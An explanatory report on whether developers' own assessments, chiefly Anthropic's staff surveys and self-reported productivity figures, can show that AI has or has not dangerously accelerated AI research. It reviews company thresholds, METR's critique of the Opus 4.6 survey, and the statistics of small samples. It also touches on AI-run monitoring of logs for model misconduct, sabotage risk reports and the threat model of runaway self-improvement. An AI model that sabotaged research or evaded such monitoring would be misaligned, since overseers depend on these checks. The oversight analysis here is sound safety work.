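# How reliable developers' own assessments are as evidence that AI has, or has not, dangerously accelerated AI research

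## What the thresholds measure and why staff judgement is used as evidence

Most companies that build frontier AI models publish a safety policy, a voluntary document that names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then have to put in place. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted it. Some of these policies cover AI's contribution to AI research and development (here shortened to "AI research"). An acceleration threshold is the level at which a company considers that contribution dangerous enough to trigger further duties.

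The company therefore has to say whether each new model has crossed the threshold. It makes this judgement largely on its own, using in-house tests, internal trends and the opinions of its staff. The judgement can be honest and still wrong, and outsiders can check only part of it.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) what it will do if it crosses its threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether it has, and the board is told afterwards. If they decide that it has, the company plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and for misconduct by staff or models. It also plans unusually ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. If it blacks out important parts of its published risk report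 (its periodic argument about the danger from all its models), it must obtain a full outside review. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it commits to delaying development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. These duties are weaker than they used to be. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, until February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to stop training past a threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

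*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could make faster AI research dangerous. AI systems improve the software behind their successors, which then improve the next generation even faster. Dangerous capabilities might then arrive before the defences against them, partly because safety is harder to measure than capability and so may be harder to speed up. Governments and other institutions already need years to respond to a new technology. The developer's researchers would also have more machine-written work to review and less first-hand understanding to draw on. Anthropic is concerned that AI research alone could make every other threat in its policy, including weapons development, mature very quickly. None of this is certain. Chan and colleagues also note that shortages of computing power could weaken the loop, and that acceleration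 would bring AI's benefits sooner too.

### The wording at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold repeatedly. It added one for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, its published account of that model's tests, defined the lower level, AI R&D-4, as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ..." The company stressed that this was a very high bar. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not meet it, because the job also requires weeks of coherent, self-directed work with other people. The higher level concerned a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, which is the combined growth of computing power and the efficiency with which developers use it.

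Version 3.0, a complete rewrite dated February 24, 2026, introduced a test that referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers found this ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of revisions that the phrase could have meant doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and that version 3.1, dated April 2, specified capabilities. Under version 3.4, dated July 8, 2026, the threshold can be crossed in two ways.

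One is substitution: Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities in the aggregate to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
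- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The word "expect" has already affected a decision about the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10, 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expects from future models. In a system card dated the previous day, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

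The July revision also made clear that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if it were much faster than it would be without AI tools. In that case, other factors that slow progress might continue to offset the speedup from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and concedes in the policy's changelog that this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

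The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or a full generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model must meet the same requirement during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework does not specify what would meet that requirement at Critical, as the forum summary *OpenAI rewrote its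 Preparedness Framework* points out. Another forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman" research scientist differs from the narrow superhuman performance that models already show.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 defines "critical capability levels" as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. It sets two for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Version 3.1, of April 17, 2026, kept critical levels for machine-learning research and moved them into one section with misalignment,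 the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

### Ability, help and pace

These definitions measure three different things. The entry-level researcher test, Anthropic's substitution test and Google DeepMind's automation level concern what a model could do if given the job. OpenAI's High level concerns how much a model helps the people who use it. Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI's one-fifth-of-the-time test and Google DeepMind's acceleration level concern the pace of progress across a company or a whole field.

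When researchers say that AI makes them twice as productive (a productivity multiplier of 2x), it almost certainly doesn't mean that research is moving twice as fast. Anthropic's worked example shows why. In a baseline year, computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81 / 3 = 27. Since 27 = 3³, that is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in a single year.

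Algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people's labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but is writing in her own name, estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithmic improvement to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens that to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of a speed-up is due to AI. She then assumes, in a deliberately simple model, that labour and experimental computing power matter equally. Research output then rises only with the square root of labour, so the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to algorithms, or between 4 and 9 times. The exact figures depend heavily on that assumption, but labour has to increase by more than algorithmic progress does as long as experiments need anything besides people.

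Staff can observe only part of how much a model helps them. An engineer knows how long a task took with Claude, but can only guess from experience how long it would have taken without it. Judging the model's ability is more speculative, because a researcher who gives it small tasks all day has to imagine how it would handle a whole job for a month.

Individual employees can hardly see the overall pace of progress. Judging it against Anthropic's wording requires comparable capability scores across several generations of models and a baseline from before AI contributed much. Anthropic gets such scores from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model. Someone must then work out how much of any speed-up came from AI and how much from extra chips and staff. Averaging the impressions of people who each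 saw only part of the work doesn't produce any of these numbers. Given the July revision, an engineer could be right that AI has multiplied her output, and Anthropic could still be right that the threshold hasn't been crossed, because overall progress has not sped up.

The figures that do relate to the pace of research lag behind it, because a jump in a capability index reflects research that is already finished. This is presumably why Anthropic allows itself to act on expectations.

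### How the automated tests ran out

For AI R&D-4, Anthropic at first relied on automated tests and did not intend to depend on staff opinion as much as it now does. The tests included hard software-engineering problems and research exercises such as speeding up low-level code, training a small language model or writing a compiler. Anthropic reasoned that these tasks are easier than a junior researcher's job, so a model that fails them can't do that job. It set scores in advance and treated any model that stayed below them as not having reached the threshold.

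That logic works in only one direction, because a model that passes may or may not be able to do the job. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe from dangerous capability. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had, in Anthropic's words, "roughly reached" the scores set in advance, though only just. The company still concluded that the model fell short of AI R&D-4, but it now also drew on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily and on general impressions of how it handled long, complex work. None of the 18 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer working remotely.

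Anthropic expected this to continue. It predicted that models would soon solve every well-defined short task that a human expert can, but would still struggle with work that takes weeks and depends on other people. It therefore thought evaluation might have to rely more on expert judgement. The prediction held for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Anthropic again ruled out AI R&D-4, this time with a survey of 16 people, and admitted that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

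Anthropic dealt with the difficulty of judging whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4 by making that judgement matter less. It had promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, because analysing that risk was a main duty for models that did. This was sensible, but it worked only for AI R&D-4. The new threshold that came two weeks later had duties of its own, so it again mattered whether a model had crossed the threshold, and this was still difficult to judge.

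Better tests could perhaps have somewhat reduced the company's reliance on staff judgement. But a realistic test of a month's research takes about a month to run and needs people to grade it, and by then the company may have a newer model. Chan and colleagues add that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and leave out the choice of which research ideas to pursue. They recommend staff surveys as one of more than a dozen measures, along with counts of researchers and records of how they spend their time, because, they argue, no single measure tracks automation well.

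OpenAI also assesses self-improvement largely in-house. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the GPT-5.5 system card names outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

### Why a rule-out needs more evidence than a warning

Ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold takes more evidence than warning that it may have. A single credible sign can justify a warning, because a mistaken warning means only that the company adopts safeguards earlier than it had to. A rule-out claim has to cover everything the model could do with better prompts, better tools and more practised users. If that claim is wrong, the company will lack safeguards it needs.

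Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Even so, a low score on such a test is poor support for ruling out a capability, though a high score would still have been a good warning.

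Anthropic took on a heavier burden of proof that same month, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold. The 2026 wording adds to that burden because AI's large share in a doubling of progress need only be *plausible*. A company that sees progress double would have to show that a large role for AI is implausible, not just that the cause is uncertain.

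A developer can also honestly say that it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, without concluding that the model has it. OpenAI publicly said this in August 2026 about Critical capability in a new model, though the announcement concerned cyberattacks rather than AI research.

METR's outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but found the report inadequate to establish this. In METR's view, the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any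 public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR has since gained closer access to Anthropic, which agreed in October 2026 to let it assess the company's models and safety practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. METR published its findings on acceleration the next month. It has the closest view of these decisions of any outside body, but it also has a prior connection to them, having introduced the kind of policy it now helps to check.

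## Staff surveys on whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic introduced a staff survey on its acceleration threshold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the model's system card, only four researchers took part, each spending more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. They took notes, kept transcripts and estimated how much more productive the model made them. Anthropic then asked them directly whether Opus 4 could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none of the four thought it could.

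Anthropic decided in advance that it would rule out AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds at the time, if fewer than half of the participants answered yes and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3x. The survey made little difference to the outcome because Opus 4 also failed the automated tests, so the verdict would be wrong only if both the staff and the tests were wrong. The model scored 0.355 on a suite of scaled-down research projects, and Anthropic considered any score below 0.6 enough for a rule-out.

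Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the same suite. The survey now mattered more, and Anthropic enlarged it to 18 people, most of them from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its coding tool. The exercise, the question and the rule stayed the same. Two participants called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, though with what Anthropic describes as meaningful caveats. None of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold.

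The rule was more permissive than it looks, because "fewer than half" of 18 participants means up to eight. Even if eight of the company's most practised users had said that the model already did a junior researcher's whole job, Anthropic could still have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold, provided the median productivity estimate stayed low. This is an odd way to judge what a model can do, because if eight people can get it to do the job, the other ten may simply have worse prompts and tools. However, heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so a yes from them might not hold for the rest of the company. Anthropic had said that it would consider the participants' descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses as well as the count.

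In February 2026, Anthropic changed whom it surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, what it asked and how it would interpret the answers. The 16 participants included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic explained that surveying only heavy users could distort the results, but conceded that people who have barely used a model can hardly judge it.

The new question was whether it was more likely than not that, within three months, Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, a grade Anthropic calls L4. Respondents were to assume some improvement in tooling and in scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks. This time Anthropic set no numerical rule, but said it would "broadly expect" a model at the threshold to receive many yes answers from most or all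 parts of the company.

These changes make the surveys hard to compare. Yes answers rose from none of 18 to an initial five of 16, but answering yes no longer required believing that the model could do the job today. Only one comparison between models is useful, because Anthropic asked participants for it directly. None of them thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

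By this point the survey was the main evidence, and Anthropic called its rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model."

### How five worried answers became none

When first asked, 11 of the 16 respondents said that an L4 replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible with the tools they had. Almost a third had therefore given an answer inconsistent with ruling one out.

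Anthropic noticed that several of these five seemed to contradict themselves. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, and some reported that it had barely made them more productive, so it was reasonable to suspect that they had misunderstood the question. Anthropic contacted all five and, by its account, each either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or thought less of the model on reflection. It then reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months.

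METR later found that this count was wrong. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic relied on the same survey and wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." One of the five had never directly said this. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic may well have been right about what the person meant, but this was its interpretation. METR proposed a more accurate summary: after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer the question.

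METR published two versions of its criticism in May 2026. The original covers the risk report as Anthropic first wrote it, and the updated version assumes Anthropic will make certain corrections. METR's web page has only a summary. The point-by-point criticism is in PDFs, which readers can find by searching for the review's title.

Another expected correction concerned the word "modest". The survey question specified "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but the risk report left the word out, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. A respondent could consistently believe that ambitious improvements would be enough but modest ones wouldn't. There was some reason to believe this. On a test of making low-level code run faster, Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its speed-up with the standard one. Anthropic took this as a sign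 that tooling was holding back some of the model's capability.

Anthropic did disclose the disagreement. The system card gives the first answers, 11, three and two, on the page after the headline result. Near the front of the card, Anthropic writes that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate an entry-level role with current or near-future scaffolding. In the next paragraph it adds that some respondents felt this would already be true with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling. A careful reader of the card could work out that the staff had been divided, but the "0 of 16" figure alone doesn't show it.

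METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. It thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges, but it had no reason to believe the pressure was strong in this case, and it rated the issue as minor.

Following up only with staff who answered yes biases the result even if nobody feels any pressure, because the number of yes answers can fall but not rise. Suppose that four of the 16 think the model could replace a junior researcher and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Three of the 12 then tick yes by mistake and one of the four ticks no, so the first count is six yes answers. If the company talks only to those six, it corrects the three mistaken answers and is left with three. If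 it had talked to everyone, it would also have found the mistaken no and counted four.

Rechecking the 11 might have turned something up. Several respondents reported that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for L4 work and sometimes finished a week-long L4 task in less than a day with some human handholding. If any of them also ticked "unlikely", their answers deserved a second look too. Their answers could still have been consistent, since the job involves far more than finishing tasks under supervision, but so could the answers of some of the five.

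### What the question and its answers left out

The most serious problem METR found with the form was its answer scale. The lowest option for the L4 question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so anyone who thought the chance was below one half had to tick the same box. If all 16 respondents privately put the chance at 30%, they would all tick "unlikely", and the company could report that none of them expected the model to meet the threshold. It could report the same if they all put the chance at 1%. At 1%, the company could reasonably say that its staff had ruled the capability out, but at 30% it could not.

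Asking staff whether something is more likely than not can't provide the affirmative case that Anthropic's policy required, however many people answer. METR suggested adding an option for a very low probability, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

The wide bottom option also makes the follow-up harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that some of the five had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, but not by how much. Someone who moved from 55% to 45% would have hardly changed her mind, but her answer on this form would have changed from yes to no.

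METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is the level of safeguards that Anthropic associated with AI R&D-4, so respondents knew what their answers were for. An opening line in bold described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 "out or in". That wording is even-handed, and METR did not think it inappropriate to mention the purpose. The heading above the crucial question was more clearly slanted. It referred to capabilities of a drop-in L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who did expect to see them had to disagree with the heading before answering. METR rated the framing as a minor issue, and nobody has measured how much difference it made.

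METR thought it a larger problem that Anthropic drew a conclusion about danger from a question about full replacement. A model can speed up research enormously without replacing anyone. Suppose a model does nine tenths of a researcher's work almost instantly and leaves her the last tenth. It isn't a drop-in replacement, so she should tick "unlikely". But if her part takes as long as before, she can finish up to ten times as many projects, given enough computing power. METR gives the example of a company in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while humans choose the overall direction. It thought this could still lead to massive increases in the rate of AI progress. The reports of week-long tasks done in under a day describe a much weaker version of this speedup, which a question about replacement doesn't measure.

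The risk report also used the answers to draw conclusions about other sciences. Anthropic argued that AI research is the field it understands best and can serve as an early proxy for automated research in other key fields. METR thought this was probably correct, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing how soon AI automates different dangerous fields. Without one, the report goes from 16 people's views about a junior job at one AI company to the conclusion that automated research of any kind poses a very low risk of catastrophe. METR rated the analysis behind this as having significant issues, and marked itself "uncertain" on whether the inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low.

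### What sixteen matching answers can establish

Sixteen people would be a small sample even under ideal conditions. Suppose they were drawn at random from similar staff, which they weren't, and all of them really answered no. If a share *p* of such staff would answer yes, the chance of drawing 16 noes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 0.17. Sixteen noes are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 17% of similar staff who would answer yes.

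The same calculation gives 53% for the four researchers who judged Opus 4, so a survey of that size could have missed disagreement among half of their colleagues. For the 18 who judged Opus 4.5, it gives 15%.

The result for Opus 4.6 also depends on how the answers are counted. If the person who never directly answered counts as a yes, the upper bound rises from 17% to about 26%. If the answers from before the follow-up are used, five of 16 people said yes (31%), with a 95% range of about 11% to 59%. Anthropic's conversations with five people therefore affected the result far more than a few extra participants would have.

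These percentages measure how many staff would tick a certain box, not the probability that the model could do the job. If the whole staff shares a mistaken belief, for instance by underestimating how much scaffolding could improve the model, they will all tick "unlikely" and be wrong.

People at one company use the same tools, read the same internal discussions and hear the same forecasts from colleagues, so groupthink may lead them to make the same errors. As a rough statistical correction, if answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* of them count as about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent answers. Nobody knows ρ for Anthropic's staff. If it were 0.2, the 16 answers would count as 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4 independent ones, and a thousand answers from the same company would count as just under 5. A bigger survey would measure staff opinion more accurately but would do almost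 nothing about the errors that staff have in common. METR recommended a larger sample but rated the small number of responses as only a minor issue.

METR was more concerned about whether the respondents were calibrated, meaning whether the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Its controlled experiments on how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports about AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that people who hadn't spent much time with a model could judge the upper limit of what it can do with better elicitation. The Opus 4.6 survey asked for this sort of judgement from a group that Anthropic had deliberately widened beyond its heaviest users.

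The first answers are some evidence against groupthink, because five people gave the less comfortable answer even though the form's heading leaned toward the other one. Two of the five said that replacement was already possible. The answers became unanimous only after Anthropic had talked to the five.

Social pressure may be more of a problem in later surveys. Anthropic knew whom to contact, so the answers weren't anonymous to the people running the survey. Employees who hear about the follow-ups will learn that only a yes leads to questions from colleagues. Most people would find that a mild deterrent at worst, but with 16 respondents, one or two people answering no to avoid the questions could change the result. However, a yes would have had little effect on the company in February 2026, since it had already promised a sabotage report either way. Employees would have more reason to hesitate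 if crossing the threshold had heavier consequences.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic could no longer use its formal tests to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but "went forward anyway based on a survey of Anthropic employees. Yikes." He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it had, and that every other company's system was worse.

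### Why METR agreed anyway, and why staff are still worth asking

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely on outside evidence. It had estimated the length of the software tasks that Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude models can complete, and it had early MirrorCode results for Opus 4.6. The public had also been using the model for months, with no credible reports that it had substantially automated any field relevant to the risk. Anthropic also privately gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model, capability-index results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful, but still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. Without that evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and might have rated some of its objections as critical, its most severe category.

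Months of uneventful public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company doesn't have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model. The evidence is also weaker for AI research than for most other fields, because a lab using a model to speed up its own work might not tell anyone.

Before release, a developer's own employees are often the only people who have used the model on real research. They use it in large, messy codebases and on tasks that can last a week, while colleagues disagree and priorities change. The automated tests included almost none of these conditions. When Anthropic introduced the survey, it argued that a representative set of test tasks might cost more and work less well than measuring AI's effects inside the company. That argument looked stronger than it had a year earlier once Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the existing tests to measure.

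Staff can also explain why a model falls short, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't show. The respondents who used Opus 4.6 reported that it lacked taste in finding simple solutions and missed consequences of its changes that the tests didn't cover. It also struggled to revise a plan when new information came in, and it lost track of context in large codebases. Of the things a junior researcher has to do, they singled out managing a week of ordinarily ambiguous work and understanding the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Because these claims are specific, someone else could give the model a week-long assignment and check whether it still fails in the same ways, or ask the same people about the same weaknesses when the next model arrives.

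Most participants in the Opus 4.5 survey would rather have lost access to the new model than to Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that the tool contributed more to their productivity than the model did. An employee asked what a model could do in three months is therefore also predicting how much its tools will improve. Staff who build those tools may know more about this than any outsider, but researchers who only use them are guessing about other people's work.

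## Self-reported productivity gains and what they imply for the pace of AI research

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much more productive Claude makes them. The average answer rose from 1.5x in August 2025 to about 12x in October 2026.

Anthropic's current threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Judging whether a reported 12x productivity multiplier puts the company past it requires knowing what respondents meant by "productive" and how much research speeds up when only the people work faster. Anthropic has published little about what respondents meant, and nobody has measured the effect on research speed well.

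### Anthropic's figures from August 2025 to October 2026

The first figure below comes from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), the next three from surveys reported in Anthropic's system cards, and the last two from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A 50% gain is the same as 1.5x, and a 100% gain is the same as 2x.

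| Date and model | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude models then in use | 132 engineers and researchers | Gain from Claude now and a year earlier; questions published | Average gain of 50%, up from a remembered 20% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | 18 people, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | Own gain after trying the model | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
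| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 16 people from several parts of the company | Own gain from the model; full wording unpublished | 30% to 700%, median 100%, mean 152% |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | About 130 people in a Slack poll | "Productivity uplift"; wording not published with the result | About 4x (geometric mean) |
| Mid-2026, Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 6x, inferred from the October figure |
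| October 2026, most capable internal model | Staff using the model, in informal Slack polls | Productivity compared with having no AI | About 12x |

The August 2025 survey is the best documented. Anthropic posted it in several of its internal Slack channels and got 68 responses. It also messaged 207 people on 20 teams directly, and 64 of them replied. The company warned that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer, that the answers weren't anonymous, and that the comparison with a year earlier relied on memory. Answers also varied widely around the average, with 14% of respondents reporting that Claude more than doubled their productivity.

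Anthropic has disclosed less about the later questions. It shared the Opus 4.6 survey form with METR in a nonpublic document, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The system card for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not release to the public, gave the 4x figure but not the poll question it came from. Anthropic later added some details about that poll in the system card for Opus 4.7.

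The figures for Opus 4.5 come from *wunan's shortform*, a forum post about what appears to be that model's system card. The median reported gain was 2x, which satisfied Anthropic's rule because the limit was 3x. If the rule had used the mean instead, the same answers would have counted against a rule-out.

A single person also had a large effect on the mean for Opus 4.6. At least one of the 16 respondents reported a gain of 700%. Without that answer, the mean falls from 152% to (16 × 152 − 700) / 15, or about 115%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic switched to a geometric mean, which gives extreme answers less weight. The 2.5x figure for Opus 4.6 and the 4x figure for Mythos Preview come from different people, different averages and possibly different questions. It's reasonable to conclude that staff found the newer model considerably more useful, but not that it was 60% more useful.

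According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the same as a whole company speeding up. News reports have made it unclear what the figure means. The Indian Express reports that staff considered themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive, while Infobae writes that they could work up to 12 times faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much," in a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

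Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a much lower number. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", and that six months earlier it had been about 5%. In surveys from the same two months, staff reported a gain of 50% in August 2025, and the Opus 4.6 respondents reported a median of 100% in February 2026. Amodei was guessing too, and he didn't define "total factor". But he and his staff could both have been right, because they were probably estimating different quantities.

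### What "4x" can mean

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes four meanings of a productivity multiplier in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

- **Serial labour acceleration.** Imagine that everyone at the company worked X times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but had no AI or only the AI of 2020. X is the factor at which the company would get as much out of this as it gets out of its current AI.
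- **Parallel labour acceleration.** Imagine instead that the company had X times as many people, with the same mix of skills and knowledge as its current staff, and again no AI.
- **Acceleration of current work.** This is how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **Share of work done by AI.** One version is the fraction of lines of code that AI wrote.

The same week of work can give different figures for how much AI helps an engineer. Suppose she works 40 hours. She spends 10 of them directing a model that writes code she would have needed 130 hours to write by hand, a 13x speedup on coding. She spends the other 30 planning, studying results and talking to colleagues, which AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same work would have taken 130 + 30 = 160 hours, so she works 4x as fast overall. The model did 130 of those 160 hours' worth of work, or 81%.

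But without AI, she would never have written all that code. Suppose only 30 hours' worth of it mattered, and the rest was dashboards and extra checks that were barely worth having. If she had no AI but worked 1.5 times as fast, she could fit 60 hours' worth of work into her week, enough for the 30 hours of planning and the 30 hours of code that mattered. Her serial labour acceleration is therefore only slightly above 1.5x. The company might have to double its staff to get the same benefit, since new people need coordinating and some work can't be split up. In that case, the parallel figure is 2x. She could truthfully answer 4x, 81%, 1.5x or 2x, depending on the question.

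Anthropic's 2025 survey suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise. Some of this work was valuable, such as exploratory research that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand, but it also included "nice-to-have" tools. For most kinds of task, respondents reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. Someone who measures productivity by output will therefore report a larger gain than someone who measures it by time saved. Some respondents spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug code they hadn't written.

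Technical workers reported larger gains in speed than in value when METR (2026) asked about each in *Measuring the self-reported impact of early-2026 AI on technical worker productivity*. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast but producing only 1.4x to 2x as much value, depending on the question. If Anthropic's staff meant speed when they reported 4x, and the same ratio held there, their value gain would be about 1.9x to 2.7x. Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew of its 2025 trial, in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

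Greenblatt considers serial labour acceleration one of the most useful quantities for judging how close a company is to automating its research. His low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview was about 1.55x, and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. He thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. If the true figure were 4x, his median estimate of the time until AI fully automates coding would have fallen from four years to about 1.3. He therefore objected to Anthropic publishing a number that could mean either roughly 1.5x or 4x while commenting that the company took the result seriously and found it consistent with internal experience.

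Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, derives a higher figure from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if each line is as good and as concise as before, all the economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone make researchers more than 2x as productive in the serial sense. That is a big assumption, since a model can easily write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree, but his estimate is still a reason not to treat 1.55x as settled.

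Averaging the answers can also mislead, even if everyone uses the same definition. Suppose a company has two equally large teams, and every project needs the same amount of work from each. AI makes the first team 16 times as productive and doesn't help the second at all. The geometric mean is the square root of 16 × 1, so the company reports 4x. Yet it finishes no more projects than before, because the second team's share of each one takes as long as it used to. If the company can move people freely between the teams, each project needs 1/16 + 1 units of work instead of 2, and it finishes about 1.9 times as many. A real company would fall somewhere in between, and AI would probably help both teams a little. Still, a company with this bottleneck can report the same average as one where everybody is four times as productive.

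### Converting a labour gain into a pace of progress

Even if a company knew that its serial labour acceleration was exactly 4x, it would still have to work out how much faster AI was improving. Greenblatt does this in two steps.

He first estimates how much faster algorithms improve. If both labour and computing power for experiments grew by a factor of X, he reasons, research would go X times as fast. If only labour grows, research speeds up by less, because there are now more ideas to test on the same number of chips. He writes this as

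algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

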